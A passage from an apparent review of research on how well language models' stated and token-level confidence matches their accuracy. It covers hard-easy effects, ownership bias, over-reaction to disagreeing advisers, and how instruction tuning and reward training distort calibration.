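p = Σ S(i) × q(i), summed over the ages from k − r to k + r

Here, S(i) is the probability that the person survives from the known age to age i. It is the product of 1 − q over the years in between.

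Suppose a man has reached 80, and the values of q at 80, 81 and 82 are 6%, 7% and 8% (invented round numbers). A guess of 81 with a radius of 1 year covers those three ages, so:

p = 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.07 + 0.94 × 0.93 × 0.08 ≈ 0.20

A model that stated 50% confidence in this guess would be over-confident by 30 points. An ordinary test needs many questions to estimate a model's chance of being right, but LifeEval gives the chance for every single question. (The researchers adopted this way of scoring after preregistering the study; the original plan was to mark each guess as inside or outside the range.)

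The same models were over-confident or under-confident on the same kind of question, depending on the radius. With the 1-year radius, they stated 34.2% confidence on average, but the true chance was 9.6%, so they were over-confident by about 25 points. With the 20-year radius, they stated 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%, so they were under-confident by about 12 points.

A straight line through those two points gives a rough idea of where one error turns into the other:

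confidence ≈ 0.29 + 0.56 × accuracy

On this line, confidence rises by only 5.6 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy, and the two are equal at an accuracy of about 66%. The line is only an illustration, since any two points lie on a line, and it does not fit the other sets. At BoolQ's accuracy of 82%, the line gives a confidence of 75%, but the models' stated confidence was 92%. Among the trivia and reading sets, over-confidence changed to under-confidence at an accuracy somewhere between 82% and 94%.

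The two kinds of model also differ greatly, which the average does not show. The hard-easy coefficient in the next table is the number of points by which over-confidence rises for each one-point fall in the chance that the best possible guess would be right. It would be 0 for a model whose confidence followed difficulty exactly, and about 1 for a model that guessed competently but was equally confident at every level of difficulty.

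| LifeEval, average per model | Chance of being right (%) | Confidence (%) | ECE (points) | Hard-easy coefficient | Correlation of confidence with true chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 54.2 | 53.5 | 3.7 | 0.17 | 0.94 |
| Six chat models | 52.8 | 66.5 | 15.0 | 0.73 | 0.48 |

Both groups guessed almost as well as the life tables allow, with the best possible guesses succeeding 56.8% of the time, but they differed in how well they judged their guesses. Claude Haiku 3 was correct nearly as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro (53.0% against 53.8%), but its average stated confidence was 80%, compared with 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Haiku's coefficient was 0.996, so its confidence hardly responded to difficulty. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest coefficient, at 0.05. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the study classes as a chat model, had a coefficient of 0.19, much closer to those of the reasoning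 models.

Some models may have done well because they had memorized the tables. Michael and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 read the models' reasoning and judge whether it used specific values from them. It found strong evidence of this in about 71% of the replies from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and in 50% of those from o3. Claude Sonnet 3.7 provides the best evidence that memory isn't the whole explanation. It is a reasoning model with only one such reply, yet its coefficient was 0.18, about average for the reasoning models. On the questions where the judge found no sign of the tables, o3's coefficient was 0.41 instead of 0.19, but there were only 36 of these, too few for a firm conclusion.

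More importantly, LifeEval is unusual because the difficulty of its questions is obvious. Anyone can see that it is harder to guess an age at death to within 1 year than to within 20. A question like "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" contains no such clue, so a model has to judge whether it knows the answer. Success on LifeEval demonstrates a different skill, the ability to turn visible uncertainty into a sensible probability. Failure is arguably more informative, since a model that ignores obvious signs of difficulty is unlikely to do better when they are hidden.

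### How much can noise explain?

A hard-easy effect can appear without any systematic tendency to over- or under-confidence. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, began with two apparently contradictory sets of findings about people. Researchers who compared average judgments with known objective probabilities generally found under-confidence, while those who grouped judgments by stated probability and counted how many were right generally found over-confidence. Erev and his colleagues reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. They then reproduced both with a model in which people judge accurately but report their judgments with random error.

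The table shows how this works, using invented numbers for a language model that answers 300 questions, 100 at each of three levels of difficulty. In each row, the model states the correct probability for 60 questions, and random error shifts its stated probability for the other 40 to one of the two wrong values.

| True chance of being right | Stated 50% | Stated 70% | Stated 90% | Mean confidence |
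|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (hard) | 60 | 20 | 20 | 62% |
| 70% (medium) | 20 | 60 | 20 | 70% |
| 90% (easy) | 20 | 20 | 60 | 78% |
| **Accuracy of these answers** | 62% | 70% | 78% | |

The bottom row groups the answers by confidence. Only 78% of the answers with a stated confidence of 90% are right, so the model looks over-confident by 12 points. The right-hand column groups the same answers by true difficulty. On the questions where the model has a 90% chance of being right, its average confidence is 78%, so it looks under-confident by 12 points. On the hard questions it looks over-confident by 12 points. Average confidence and average accuracy are both 70%, so the model has no overall bias.

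The errors do not cancel within the easy and hard rows because confidence cannot go beyond the ends of the scale. On an easy question the model's confidence is already at the highest value, so an error can only lower it, and on a hard question an error can only raise it. Juslin and colleagues call this a *scale-end effect*. They also describe a second artefact, caused by chance variation in measured accuracy. Suppose a person has a true accuracy of 75% on each of four tests and always states 75% confidence. If chance makes the scores 80%, 70%, 80% and 70%, the person appears under-confident on the two tests that look easy and over-confident on the two that look hard.

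Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, gives a general condition. Let d be the accuracy on a test and f the average confidence, so that over-confidence is f − d. Across a series of tests, the covariance between accuracy and over-confidence is:

cov(d, f − d) = sd(d) × [sd(f) × corr(d, f) − sd(d)]

The hard-easy effect is a negative covariance between over-confidence (f − d) and accuracy (d), where f is confidence. It occurs whenever sd(f) × corr(d, f) is smaller than sd(d), which is always true if confidence varies less than accuracy from test to test. Even a perfectly calibrated judge shows the effect, because luck adds variation to accuracy but not to confidence. A student who writes down random numbers as confidence ratings shows it too. Merkle concludes that the effect can't support any particular theory of how people judge their confidence.

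In people, these artefacts account for much of the effect. In 17 sets of data from their own laboratory, with questions sampled at random from a defined domain, Juslin and colleagues found that over-confidence fell by 6.3 points for every 10-point rise in accuracy. After they corrected for scale-end effects and luck, the fall was 2.0 points, with a margin of error that included zero. Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who call over-confidence a regression artefact appear to mean something quite different by "over-confidence" from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain.

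Michael and colleagues also attribute the hard-easy effect in language models partly to noise, since confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy, but their LifeEval results suggest that random noise explains only a small part of the effect. Sampling error in the accuracy figures can't contribute, because the life tables give the true probability that an answer is correct. A perfectly calibrated model would therefore have no gap between confidence and accuracy at any radius.

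Scale-end effects can contribute to the gap, but they look too small to explain it. Juslin and colleagues estimated the variance of people's reporting errors at 0.02, which is a standard deviation of about 14 points. If a model's confidence varied by that much around a true chance of 9.6%, and it stated 0% whenever the result was negative, its average confidence would be about 12%, compared with the actual 34.2%. At the 20-year radius, the same noise would lower confidence from 92.0% to about 89%, compared with the actual 80.5%. This calculation is rough, because the true chance also varies among questions with the same radius. But noise could explain the whole gap only if it were so large that confidence was almost unrelated to the question.

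Over-confidence also persists at higher accuracies than scale-end effects alone would produce. These effects pull confidence toward the middle of the scale. For two-option questions, where confidence runs from 50% to 100%, over-confidence should therefore give way to under-confidence near 75% accuracy, as it does in people. LifeEval's scale runs from 0% to 100%, with its middle at 50%, but the illustrative line crosses at 66%. On BoolQ, which has two options, noise alone should produce slight under-confidence at an accuracy of 82%, but ten of the eleven models were over-confident. Juslin and colleagues proposed that over-confidence counts as evidence of a real bias when accuracy is above 75% and the questions are representative. BoolQ does not fully meet this standard, because its questions are not a random sample from a defined domain and some reference answers may be wrong. The results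 still suggest a general upward bias in stated confidence, in addition to confidence that changes too little with difficulty.

A user who sees a stated 90% and wants to know how often such answers are right needs the table's bottom row, while a developer who wants to know how a model behaves on easy questions needs the right-hand column. A report of "under-confidence on easy questions" doesn't imply that a user should revise every high figure upward. For the imaginary model, the user should revise a stated 90% down to 78%.

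### Are models less sensitive to difficulty than people?

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology at high-school, college and expert level. They compared the results with Moore and Healy's human data and report the same general pattern in models and people, but the models' confidence changed less with difficulty.

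Claude 3 Sonnet's estimated confidence fell much less than its accuracy on harder questions. It got 59.5% of the high-school chemistry questions right and 28.9% of the expert physics questions. Adding ECE to accuracy, as in the previous section, gives an estimated average confidence of about 90% on the chemistry and 85% on the physics. Confidence therefore fell by about 2 points for every 10-point drop in accuracy, compared with 5.6 points on the LifeEval line.

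The evidence for under-confidence is much weaker in this study. On high-school and college biology, the three models got between 87% and 96% right, and the ECE of their ordinary stated confidence was between 1.4 and 4.2 points, so they can't have been under-confident by more than that. Larger under-confidence appeared only when Xu and colleagues tried their proposed remedy, which is to ask a model for its confidence without asking for an answer.

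Xu and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with people. They could not obtain the questions that Moore and Healy had used, so the people and the models took different tests. The gap between LifeEval and BoolQ suggests that a test's format can change how strongly confidence follows accuracy. In a fairer comparison now under way, Don Moore, a co-author of both the LifeEval study and the 2008 paper, has had people and language models do the same task of guessing how others answered a survey, and then estimate their own performance. The Social Science Prediction Platform's *Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models* collected forecasts of the outcome until November 30, 2026.

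### The Dunning-Kruger comparison

The same questions can be harder for one model than for another, as they were on LSAT-AR. The Dunning-Kruger effect is the finding that people with little skill in a field tend to overestimate their ability. *The Dunning-Kruger Effect in Large Language Models* (Ghosh and Panday, 2026) reports a similar pattern in four models. Each model answered 1,500 questions from each of four tests. Three were multiple choice, and the fourth, TriviaQA, required written answers. Moonshot's Kimi K2 had by far the lowest accuracy (23.3%) and the largest ECE (72.6 points). Claude Haiku 4.5 had an accuracy of 75.4% and the smallest ECE (12.2 points).

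Ghosh and Panday's study also appears to contradict the finding of under-confidence on easy questions. Only one of its 16 combinations of model and test shows under-confidence: Claude Haiku 4.5 on HellaSwag, a set of sentence-completion questions, with 74.0% confidence and 82.9% accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro was over-confident on a set of science questions, with 99.9% confidence and 92.0% accuracy. Michael and colleagues found the same model slightly under-confident on SciQ, with 95.4% confidence and 97.6% accuracy. The response format may explain part of the conflict, since Ghosh and Panday asked for one number rather than a probability for each option. When Michael and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a single number, on BoolQ, it stated 99.4% confidence. But it also stated 98.0% on LSAT-AR, where it gave a probability for each option, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

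Two problems give strong reason to doubt the data behind the Dunning-Kruger claim. Kimi K2's reported accuracy on HellaSwag is 6.6%, although random guessing among the four options would get 25%. A likely cause is that the grading program often failed to read the chosen option. The reported standard deviations of confidence are also impossibly large. On a scale from 0 to 100, scores with a mean of m can't have a standard deviation above √(m × (100 − m)). For Claude Haiku 4.5, with a mean of 86.0, that limit is 34.7, but the paper gives 41.0 and treats it as a sign of well-adjusted confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the limit is 7.1, but the paper gives 16.1.

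Without Kimi K2, the pattern mostly disappears. The other three models had accuracies of 80.9%, 75.4% and 70.9% and were over-confident by 19, 11 and 27 points respectively, so the model with the middle accuracy was the least over-confident.

Even sound data would not settle the matter, because if every model stated about 95% confidence regardless of its ability, the weakest would automatically be the most over-confident. Yarkoni (2010), in *what the Dunning-Kruger effect is and isn’t*, notes that the most common criticism of the effect in people is similar, that it reflects regression to the mean. The LSAT-AR results are better evidence that weak models are more over-confident than strong ones on the same questions. Those results can be explained by confidence differing much less between models than accuracy does, without weak models being especially poor at judging their own ability.

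### Written answers

Most of this evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. The models wrote their own answers in only one of the six sets, LifeEval, where they guessed ages, which is very different from recalling facts.

In one small test, Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o write answers to 100 factual questions from each of two sets. On NQ-open, it got 74% right and stated 77% confidence on average, a gap too small to distinguish from chance with 100 questions. On SimpleQA, it got only 31% right but stated 87% confidence. The two sets differ in style as well as difficulty, but GPT-4o's stated confidence was 10 points higher on the harder set, so it tracked difficulty even less than the chat models' confidence did on LifeEval.

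Under-confidence on easy written questions has less support, and it seems to depend on how researchers ask for confidence. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash was under-confident by 13 points when it gave its confidence in a second step, after answering. Its ordinary stated confidence on the same questions had an ECE of only 3 points, so it was under-confident by at most 3 points there. Chhikara found that large models can be worse calibrated on easier questions, but measured this with ECE, which doesn't distinguish over-confidence from under-confidence. GPT-4o's ECE of 7.1 points on written trivia answers, at an accuracy of 89.7%, could reflect an average confidence of either 97% or 83%.

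## Confidence in the model's own answer and its loss under challenge

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given the answer, and on whether anyone disagrees with it.

### The model's answer or the user's

A chat model receives a conversation as one text, with labels that mark each message as the user's or the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used these labels to test for what they call *ownership bias*. They gave the model a question and an answer and asked how sure it was that the answer was correct. The answer appeared either in the model's own message or in the user's message with the question.

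They tested six open instruction-tuned models, small and large versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The main questions came from MMLU, a four-option test covering 57 subjects. They measured confidence as P(True), as a stated percentage, and as a choice among seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to evenly spaced numbers. The table shows how many points higher average confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

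| Questions and models | P(True) | Percentage | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, four options; six open models | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU, four options; GPT-5.2 | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |
| MMLU, no options shown; six open models | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K, arithmetic word problems; six open models | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions; six open models | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |

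All the averages are positive, but the models differ greatly. On four-option MMLU, stated percentages rose by 1.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B and 35.4 points for Qwen3 30B.

*Sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with the user, would produce the opposite result, because a sycophantic model should be more confident in an answer that comes from the user. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model instead treats the fact that it gave an answer as a sign that the answer is right.

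The two versions also differ slightly in wording. The request for a percentage or a phrase referred to "your answer" when the answer was in the model's message, and to "the answer" otherwise. The experiment can't separate the effect of this wording from the effect of the answer's position.

A more serious limitation is that, in the main test, the models had not chosen the answers. The researchers put each of the four options into the model's message in turn and asked how confident it was in that option. Three of every four "own" answers were therefore wrong, and many were probably options the model would never have picked. In ordinary use, people ask a model about the answer it thought best. Its confidence in that answer may already be close to 100%, which would leave little room for ownership to raise it.

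The test does show that the models' confidence was inconsistent. Only one option can be right, so confidence in the four options should add up to 100%. When the options appeared as the model's own answers, the average total was between about 198% and 315%, depending on how confidence was measured. When they appeared as the user's, it was lower, between about 135% and 243%.

The open-ended version of MMLU answers only part of this objection. The models saw one answer and no list of options, and their confidence still rose when the answer was presented as their own, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing the alternatives. But Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not say whether the models wrote these answers themselves or how the answers were graded. If the answers were again the options from the original test, the models were still rating answers they had not chosen. A direct test would be to have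 the models write an answer, then measure their confidence with that answer in each position.

### Presenting the answer as the user's

The finding suggests copying the model's answer into a user message before asking how confident the model is. This remedy needs no retraining and only one extra request. On four-option MMLU, it lowered average ECE from 29 to 19 points for P(True), from 61 to 43 for percentages and from 50 to 24 for words.

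A lower ECE does not necessarily mean better discrimination. Because one option in four is right, assigning 25% to every option would give an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of 0.1875. After the remedy, the models' average Brier score was 0.208 for P(True), 0.352 for percentages and 0.181 for words. Only words did better than the constant 25%, and the margin was small.

Part of the improvement comes from lowering the confidence scores. If a model's confidence is too high by 40 points on average, subtracting 40 points from every score would cut its Brier score by 0.40² = 0.16 without changing how it ranks the answers. For a model that is over-confident at every confidence level, ECE equals this average excess, so squaring the published ECE gives a rough estimate of how much subtraction alone would lower the Brier score.

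After this subtraction, the average Brier score for percentages would be 0.166 with the answer in the model's message and 0.161 with the answer in the user's. The remedy therefore improved percentages only slightly more than subtraction alone would have. For words, the scores would be 0.179 and 0.113, and most of this much larger difference comes from the two Qwen3 models. When using words, these models may have ranked the options better, or they may have kept the same ranking but widened the gaps between right and wrong options. AUROC would distinguish these explanations, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report it.

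*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that models often fail to correct errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors appear in outside text, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. This gives some reason to expect that confidence will better separate right answers from wrong ones after the user's message, if that message makes a model more critical of wrong answers in particular. But correcting an error is a different task from stating a probability, and adding the word "Wait" after the model's own mistake also led it to correct more errors.

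The remedy can also lower confidence too much. For Qwen3 4B, it lowered average P(True) by 16 points but left ECE at 21. At least 8 of those 21 points must come from under-confidence. The remedy would probably make a model that is already under-confident on easy questions even more so.

### A visible first answer and an opposing adviser

Kumaran and colleagues studied how a model behaves when it can change its answer. In their main experiment, they asked Gemma 3 12B two-option questions about the latitudes of cities. They measured the model's initial confidence as the probability of its chosen option, after a statistical correction.

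A second prompt then gave the model advice that supposedly came from another language model, along with this adviser's stated accuracy, from 50% to 100%. The adviser agreed with the model's first answer, disagreed or gave no opinion. The prompt either showed the first answer or hid it. Researchers can't make this comparison with people, who remember what they said, but a language model has no access to its first answer unless the prompt contains it.

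When the first answer was visible and the adviser gave no opinion, Gemma never changed its answer. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma changed its answer 39% of the time if the first answer was visible and 85% of the time if it was hidden. The rates were similar for OpenAI's o1-preview (36% and 82%). GPT-4o usually changed its answer in both cases (84% and 88%). By contrast, DeepSeek 7B changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed.

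Seeing its first answer raised Gemma's confidence in that answer by about 21 points, although the answer contained no new information about the city. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*. In a further test, they told Gemma that the visible answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed its mind about equally often whether the answer was visible (33%) or hidden (31%), so the effect depends on the answer being the model's own, as in the ownership experiment.

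In the other test, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers secretly replaced its visible answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed the answer 75% of the time, compared with 9% when its real answer was visible. Simple copying therefore can't be the full explanation, at least on a question this easy.

### How much an opposing opinion should count

Some loss of confidence is reasonable when a competent adviser disagrees. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the right amount. Let p be the model's initial confidence and a the adviser's accuracy. If the model's answer is right, the adviser disagrees only by being wrong, which has probability 1 − a. If the model's answer is wrong, the adviser disagrees by being right, which has probability a. After the adviser disagrees, the model's confidence in its first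 answer should therefore be:

p × (1 − a) / [p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × a]

This assumes that the model and the adviser make their mistakes independently. If the model is 80% confident and the adviser is 70% accurate, the model's confidence should fall by 17 points, to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14) = 0.63, and it should keep its answer.

When its first answer was hidden and the adviser disagreed, Gemma 3 12B's confidence moved on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule allows. In this example, its confidence would fall 43 points, to 37%, and it would switch to the other city. When the adviser agreed, Gemma's confidence moved on average only 1.1 times the correct amount, which in this example is a rise from 80% to 90%.

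Gemma's thresholds for changing its answer show the same excess. Under Bayes' rule, a model should switch only if its initial confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. With advisers of 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy, Gemma switched more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%, 92% and 96%, respectively.

The clearest case is the 50% adviser, whose advice carries no information on a two-option question because it is right half the time. The formula therefore leaves every value of p unchanged, so an error in Gemma's initial confidence can't justify the extra weight Gemma gave this adviser.

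### Over-confident and then under-confident about one answer

The next table shows how many percentage points final confidence in the first answer was above or below the level that Bayes' rule gives.

| Adviser | First answer | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No opinion | Hidden | +0.1 | −7.9 | −15.4 |
| No opinion | Visible | +21.0 | +14.4 | +13.6 |
| Agrees | Hidden | +5.1 | +2.7 | −1.5 |
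| Agrees | Visible | +9.0 | +6.9 | +4.7 |
| Disagrees | Hidden | −30.0 | −33.8 | −31.2 |
| Disagrees | Visible | +8.6 | +0.7 | −25.0 |

GPT-4o can be both over-confident and under-confident about the same answer. Suppose its initial confidence is 70%. If it then sees its answer again and gets no advice, it should still be 70% confident, but the average error in the table would put it at about 84%. If an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, its confidence should fall to 50% by Bayes' rule, but the average error would put it at about 25%. The over-confidence comes from seeing its own answer, and the under-confidence comes from giving too much weight to disagreement.

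When the model's earlier answer was visible, as it is in an ordinary conversation, only GPT-4o became under-confident after the adviser disagreed. In both Gemma models the two errors roughly cancelled out, so Gemma 3 27B's final confidence was almost exactly right. Gemma was heavily under-confident only when the prompt hid its first answer, so that result is weak evidence about how Gemma reacts when a user objects.

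These gaps compare the model's final confidence with a value calculated starting from its initial confidence, whereas the signed gap used elsewhere compares confidence with the share of answers that were right. For GPT-4o, the initial confidence still had an ECE of 14 points after correction.

Kumaran and colleagues found both effects again in their four-option version of SimpleQA, and a statistical model fitted to those data also predicted Gemma's behaviour on multiple-choice arithmetic. They did not test written answers.

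### Challenges to written answers

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, studied short written answers from several open models, the largest with 32 billion parameters. After each answer, the user might, for example, ask again, agree, object without offering an alternative, or object and name a right or wrong alternative. Naming an alternative had the largest effect, and models often adopted the named answer whether or not it was right. Objecting without an alternative, as in "I think that's wrong", led models to change some right answers to wrong ones but hardly ever to correct a wrong one.

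Whether confidence fell depended on how Tran measured it. In Qwen2.5-7B, stated confidence fell as the conversation went on, even when the user had supplied the right answer and accuracy was rising, but length-normalized token probability often rose in the same replies. P(True) hardly changed when the user asked again or agreed, but it fell by 26 points on average when the user argued for a wrong answer.

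When answers switched from right to wrong, P(True) fell by 85 points, as it should for wrong answers. The model had repeated the user's answer while assigning it a low probability of being true. Measuring only stated confidence would have missed this. The drop in stated confidence occurred mostly in Qwen2.5-7B, so it may not be a general response to a long conversation.

Tran's results also limit how much ownership bias can explain. Qwen2.5-7B still had 81 trivia answers wrong after the user asked once more. Starting a new conversation, which removes the first answer from view, corrected none of them. When the user named the right answer, the model corrected 75% to 95% of them, depending on the phrasing. These errors probably persist because the model would give the same wrong answer from scratch, not because its earlier answer biases it.

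Opposition doesn't always lower confidence either. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of three rounds, each model privately rated its chance of winning. Both sides often gave themselves a high chance, although only one could win. Opposition may have had much less effect in these debates because each model had a side to argue for, whereas Kumaran and colleagues' models only had to answer a factual question and were told how accurate the adviser was.

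### Estimates before and after a task

A model can also revise its confidence without being challenged, simply because it has attempted the questions. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared how people and chatbots do this. In three of its studies, participants did a short practice round with feedback and predicted how many questions they would get right. They then did the main task without feedback and estimated how many they had got right.

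In the first of these studies, participants wrote down what each of 20 quick sketches showed. The other two used two-option questions, with 22 about general knowledge in one study and 30 about life at an unnamed university in the other. Each cell gives the average number correct, then the estimate before the task, then the estimate after it.

| Participants | Sketches (of 20) | General knowledge (of 22) | University (of 30) |
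|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 / 13.1 / 12.9 | 11.5 / 11.2 / 9.7 | 15.5 / 18.0 / 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 / 13.2 / 16.1 | 13.8 / 17.1 / 17.2 | 16.3 / 22.7 / 22.9 |
| Gemini | 0.9 / 10.0 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 14.8 / 16.5 | 16.7 / 17.8 / 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 16.2 / 14.1 / 15.1 | 19.3 / 18.9 / 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 13.2 / 14.8 / 13.7 | 14.1 / 18.0 / 17.5 |

People lowered their average estimate every time, while ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet raised theirs. Gemini did worst on the sketches. It recognised about one in 20, but its estimate rose from 10 to 14 after the task.

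The table shows that Claude Haiku lowered its estimate in both studies that included it, and that its estimates became more accurate. It therefore doesn't fully support Bittel's claim that only the people appeared able to adjust their expectations (*AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's own account of the research).

Lowering an estimate can make it less accurate. On the general-knowledge questions, people's first estimate of their score was nearly right, but their second was below 11, the score they could expect from guessing. Claude Sonnet had first underestimated its score on the same questions, so its higher second estimate was more accurate.

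Cash and colleagues suggest that people learn from the experience of answering, for instance from how easily an answer came to mind, and that language models lack such cues. The choice-supportive bias is another possible explanation. By the end of the task, the conversation contains all of the model's answers, and their presence could raise its confidence. One could test this by asking for the second estimate with those answers presented as someone else's, but Cash and colleagues did not. The models they tested date from 2024 and early 2025, and Claude Haiku's results suggest that the pattern varies between models.

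*EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) had eight models judge their own progress while carrying out physical tasks, and the models were generally over-confident. Their confidence was still higher for correct judgments than for incorrect ones more often than chance would predict, with AUROC between 53% and 93% depending on the model and the type of judgment.

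## Why models misstate their confidence: training and internal computation

An instruction-tuned model differs from its base model mainly in its later training, so comparing the two shows fairly directly how that training affects confidence.

### Before and after instruction tuning

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six such pairs on MMLU, the four-option test, using the probabilities of the option letters as confidence. They also ran each instruction-tuned model without the chat format (the labels that mark who wrote each message) to separate the effect of the training from that of the format. The table gives ECE in percentage points and accuracy in percent.

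| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no chat format | ECE, tuned, chat format | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 62.8 | 69.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 | 74.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 | 67.7 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 58.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
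| Average | 6.2 | 19.3 | 22.0 | 68.1 | 72.9 |

Instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added another 2.7. Both raised ECE in all six pairs. Accuracy also rose, so the tuned models' higher ECE was not due to a drop in accuracy.

Gemma 3 4B is the extreme case. After tuning, it got 42% of answers wrong in the chat format and had an ECE of 42 points, as expected of a model that gives almost 100% confidence to every answer it picks. (The paper describes scoring all four options, but the ECE could be this high only if just the chosen option was scored.) The base version was less accurate, but its average confidence was at most 56%.

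The figures are approximate. Fifteen of the paper's eighteen accuracy figures are whole multiples of 1/285, so the test probably had only 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects. With so few questions, chance could explain much of the base models' 6 points, but not an average rise of 13 points.

These results concern token probabilities. Base models were already poor at stating their confidence. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked for a percentage for each option in turn, the base models had an average ECE of 39 points, compared with 61 for the tuned models in the chat format. For P(True), the figures were 10 and 29. Instruction tuning makes stated confidence less accurate but can't be the only cause of the error.

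### Why a base model can be calibrated over meanings

On a multiple-choice test, the answer is a single token, and next-token training directly penalizes wrong probabilities for single tokens. It is less obvious why a base model should be calibrated on written answers, because their probability is spread over many wordings. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* argues that it should be, and defines semantic confidence as the share of answers that have the most common meaning.

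Suppose that, on a large set of questions, a base model puts 70% of its probability on wordings of one leading answer, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Now multiply the probability of every wording of the leading answer by 6/7 and the probability of everything else by 4/3. The leading answer falls to 60%. If the training text gives the right answers, the average log loss per question changes by:

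−0.6 × ln(6/7) − 0.4 × ln(4/3) ≈ 0.092 − 0.115 = −0.023

This change lowers the loss, so training that minimizes log loss should already have made it. More generally, the paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when rescaling the leading answer's probability according to its current value cannot lower the loss.

The other steps are less secure. The argument assumes that training finds every improvement that is easy for the model to learn, and it also requires this adjustment to be easy to learn. A model writes one token at a time. To make "Michio Sugeno" less likely in all its wordings, including "The award went to Michio Sugeno", it has to change the probabilities of its first token, before any name appears. It can do that only if it can already predict how likely it is to give each answer, though it doesn't need to know which answer is right. The paper supports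 these steps with proofs of weaker claims and with experimental evidence.

Calibration may fail when the argument's conditions don't hold. Reinforcement learning does not minimize log loss, so there is no reason to expect calibration after it. Step-by-step reasoning removes the other condition, because a model that must work out a sum usually can't predict the result beforehand. The paper also makes an exception for questions unlike the training text, such as those in TruthfulQA. A model that has learned a common misconception can match its training text well and still be wrong.

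The researchers ran more than 650 tests, drawing 50 answers to each question. Two of the four question sets were factual (TriviaQA and SimpleQA) and two were mathematical. Base models that answered briefly were well calibrated, almost regardless of size. This held even on SimpleQA, where a base model's accuracy was low and its repeated answers disagreed about as much as that accuracy warranted.

That result bears on the earlier question of whether SimpleQA exaggerates over-confidence because its questions were chosen from those that models failed. If selection alone were enough to cause large errors, base models should look over-confident on SimpleQA too. They mostly did not, although many were small and may make different mistakes from the models used to select the questions.

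Many of the instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, and on TriviaQA and SimpleQA they were mainly over-confident. The paper also compares three versions of one model family, starting with the base model, Mistral 7B. The second version was trained further to imitate example responses, which still minimizes log loss. The third also had direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses and does not minimize log loss. The first two were better calibrated than the third, which was badly miscalibrated. This is what the argument predicts, though the comparison covers only one family.

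The tests of step-by-step reasoning covered only mathematics. On grade-school problems, base models that reasoned were under-confident, because their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the 50 samples. Suppose 70% of the samples agree on the right answer to every question. The most common answer is then always right, so a confidence of 70% is 30 points too low. But a user who sees only one sample has a 70% chance of getting a right answer, so 70% is the correct confidence for that user.

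To test the proposed mechanism, the researchers trained small add-ons for five sizes of Qwen2.5 to predict the distribution of each model's final answers from the question alone. The original model was usually well calibrated where the add-on succeeded, but calibration was poor where it failed, which happened mostly when the model reasoned step by step.

The theory does not cover stated confidence. Training text contains many phrases such as "I'm 90% sure", but they describe how sure the writer was. A model can learn to reproduce these phrases with numbers unrelated to its own accuracy, which would fit the base models' 39-point ECE on stated percentages.

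### Rewards for confident answers and for guessing

Training on rewards changes which probabilities are best for the model. Suppose that, on questions like the one about the Rosenblatt Award, a model's leading answer is right 70% of the time and its second answer is right the other 30%. Log loss is lowest when the model gives the leading answer 70% of the time. Now suppose that training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model gives the leading answer with probability q, its expected reward is:

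0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

This is highest at q = 1, so the best policy is to always give the leading answer. The share of right answers rises from 58% (0.7² + 0.3²) to 70%, but semantic confidence rises to 100%, so the model is now over-confident by 30 points. Developers usually limit how far this training can move a model from its starting point, so the actual shift is smaller.

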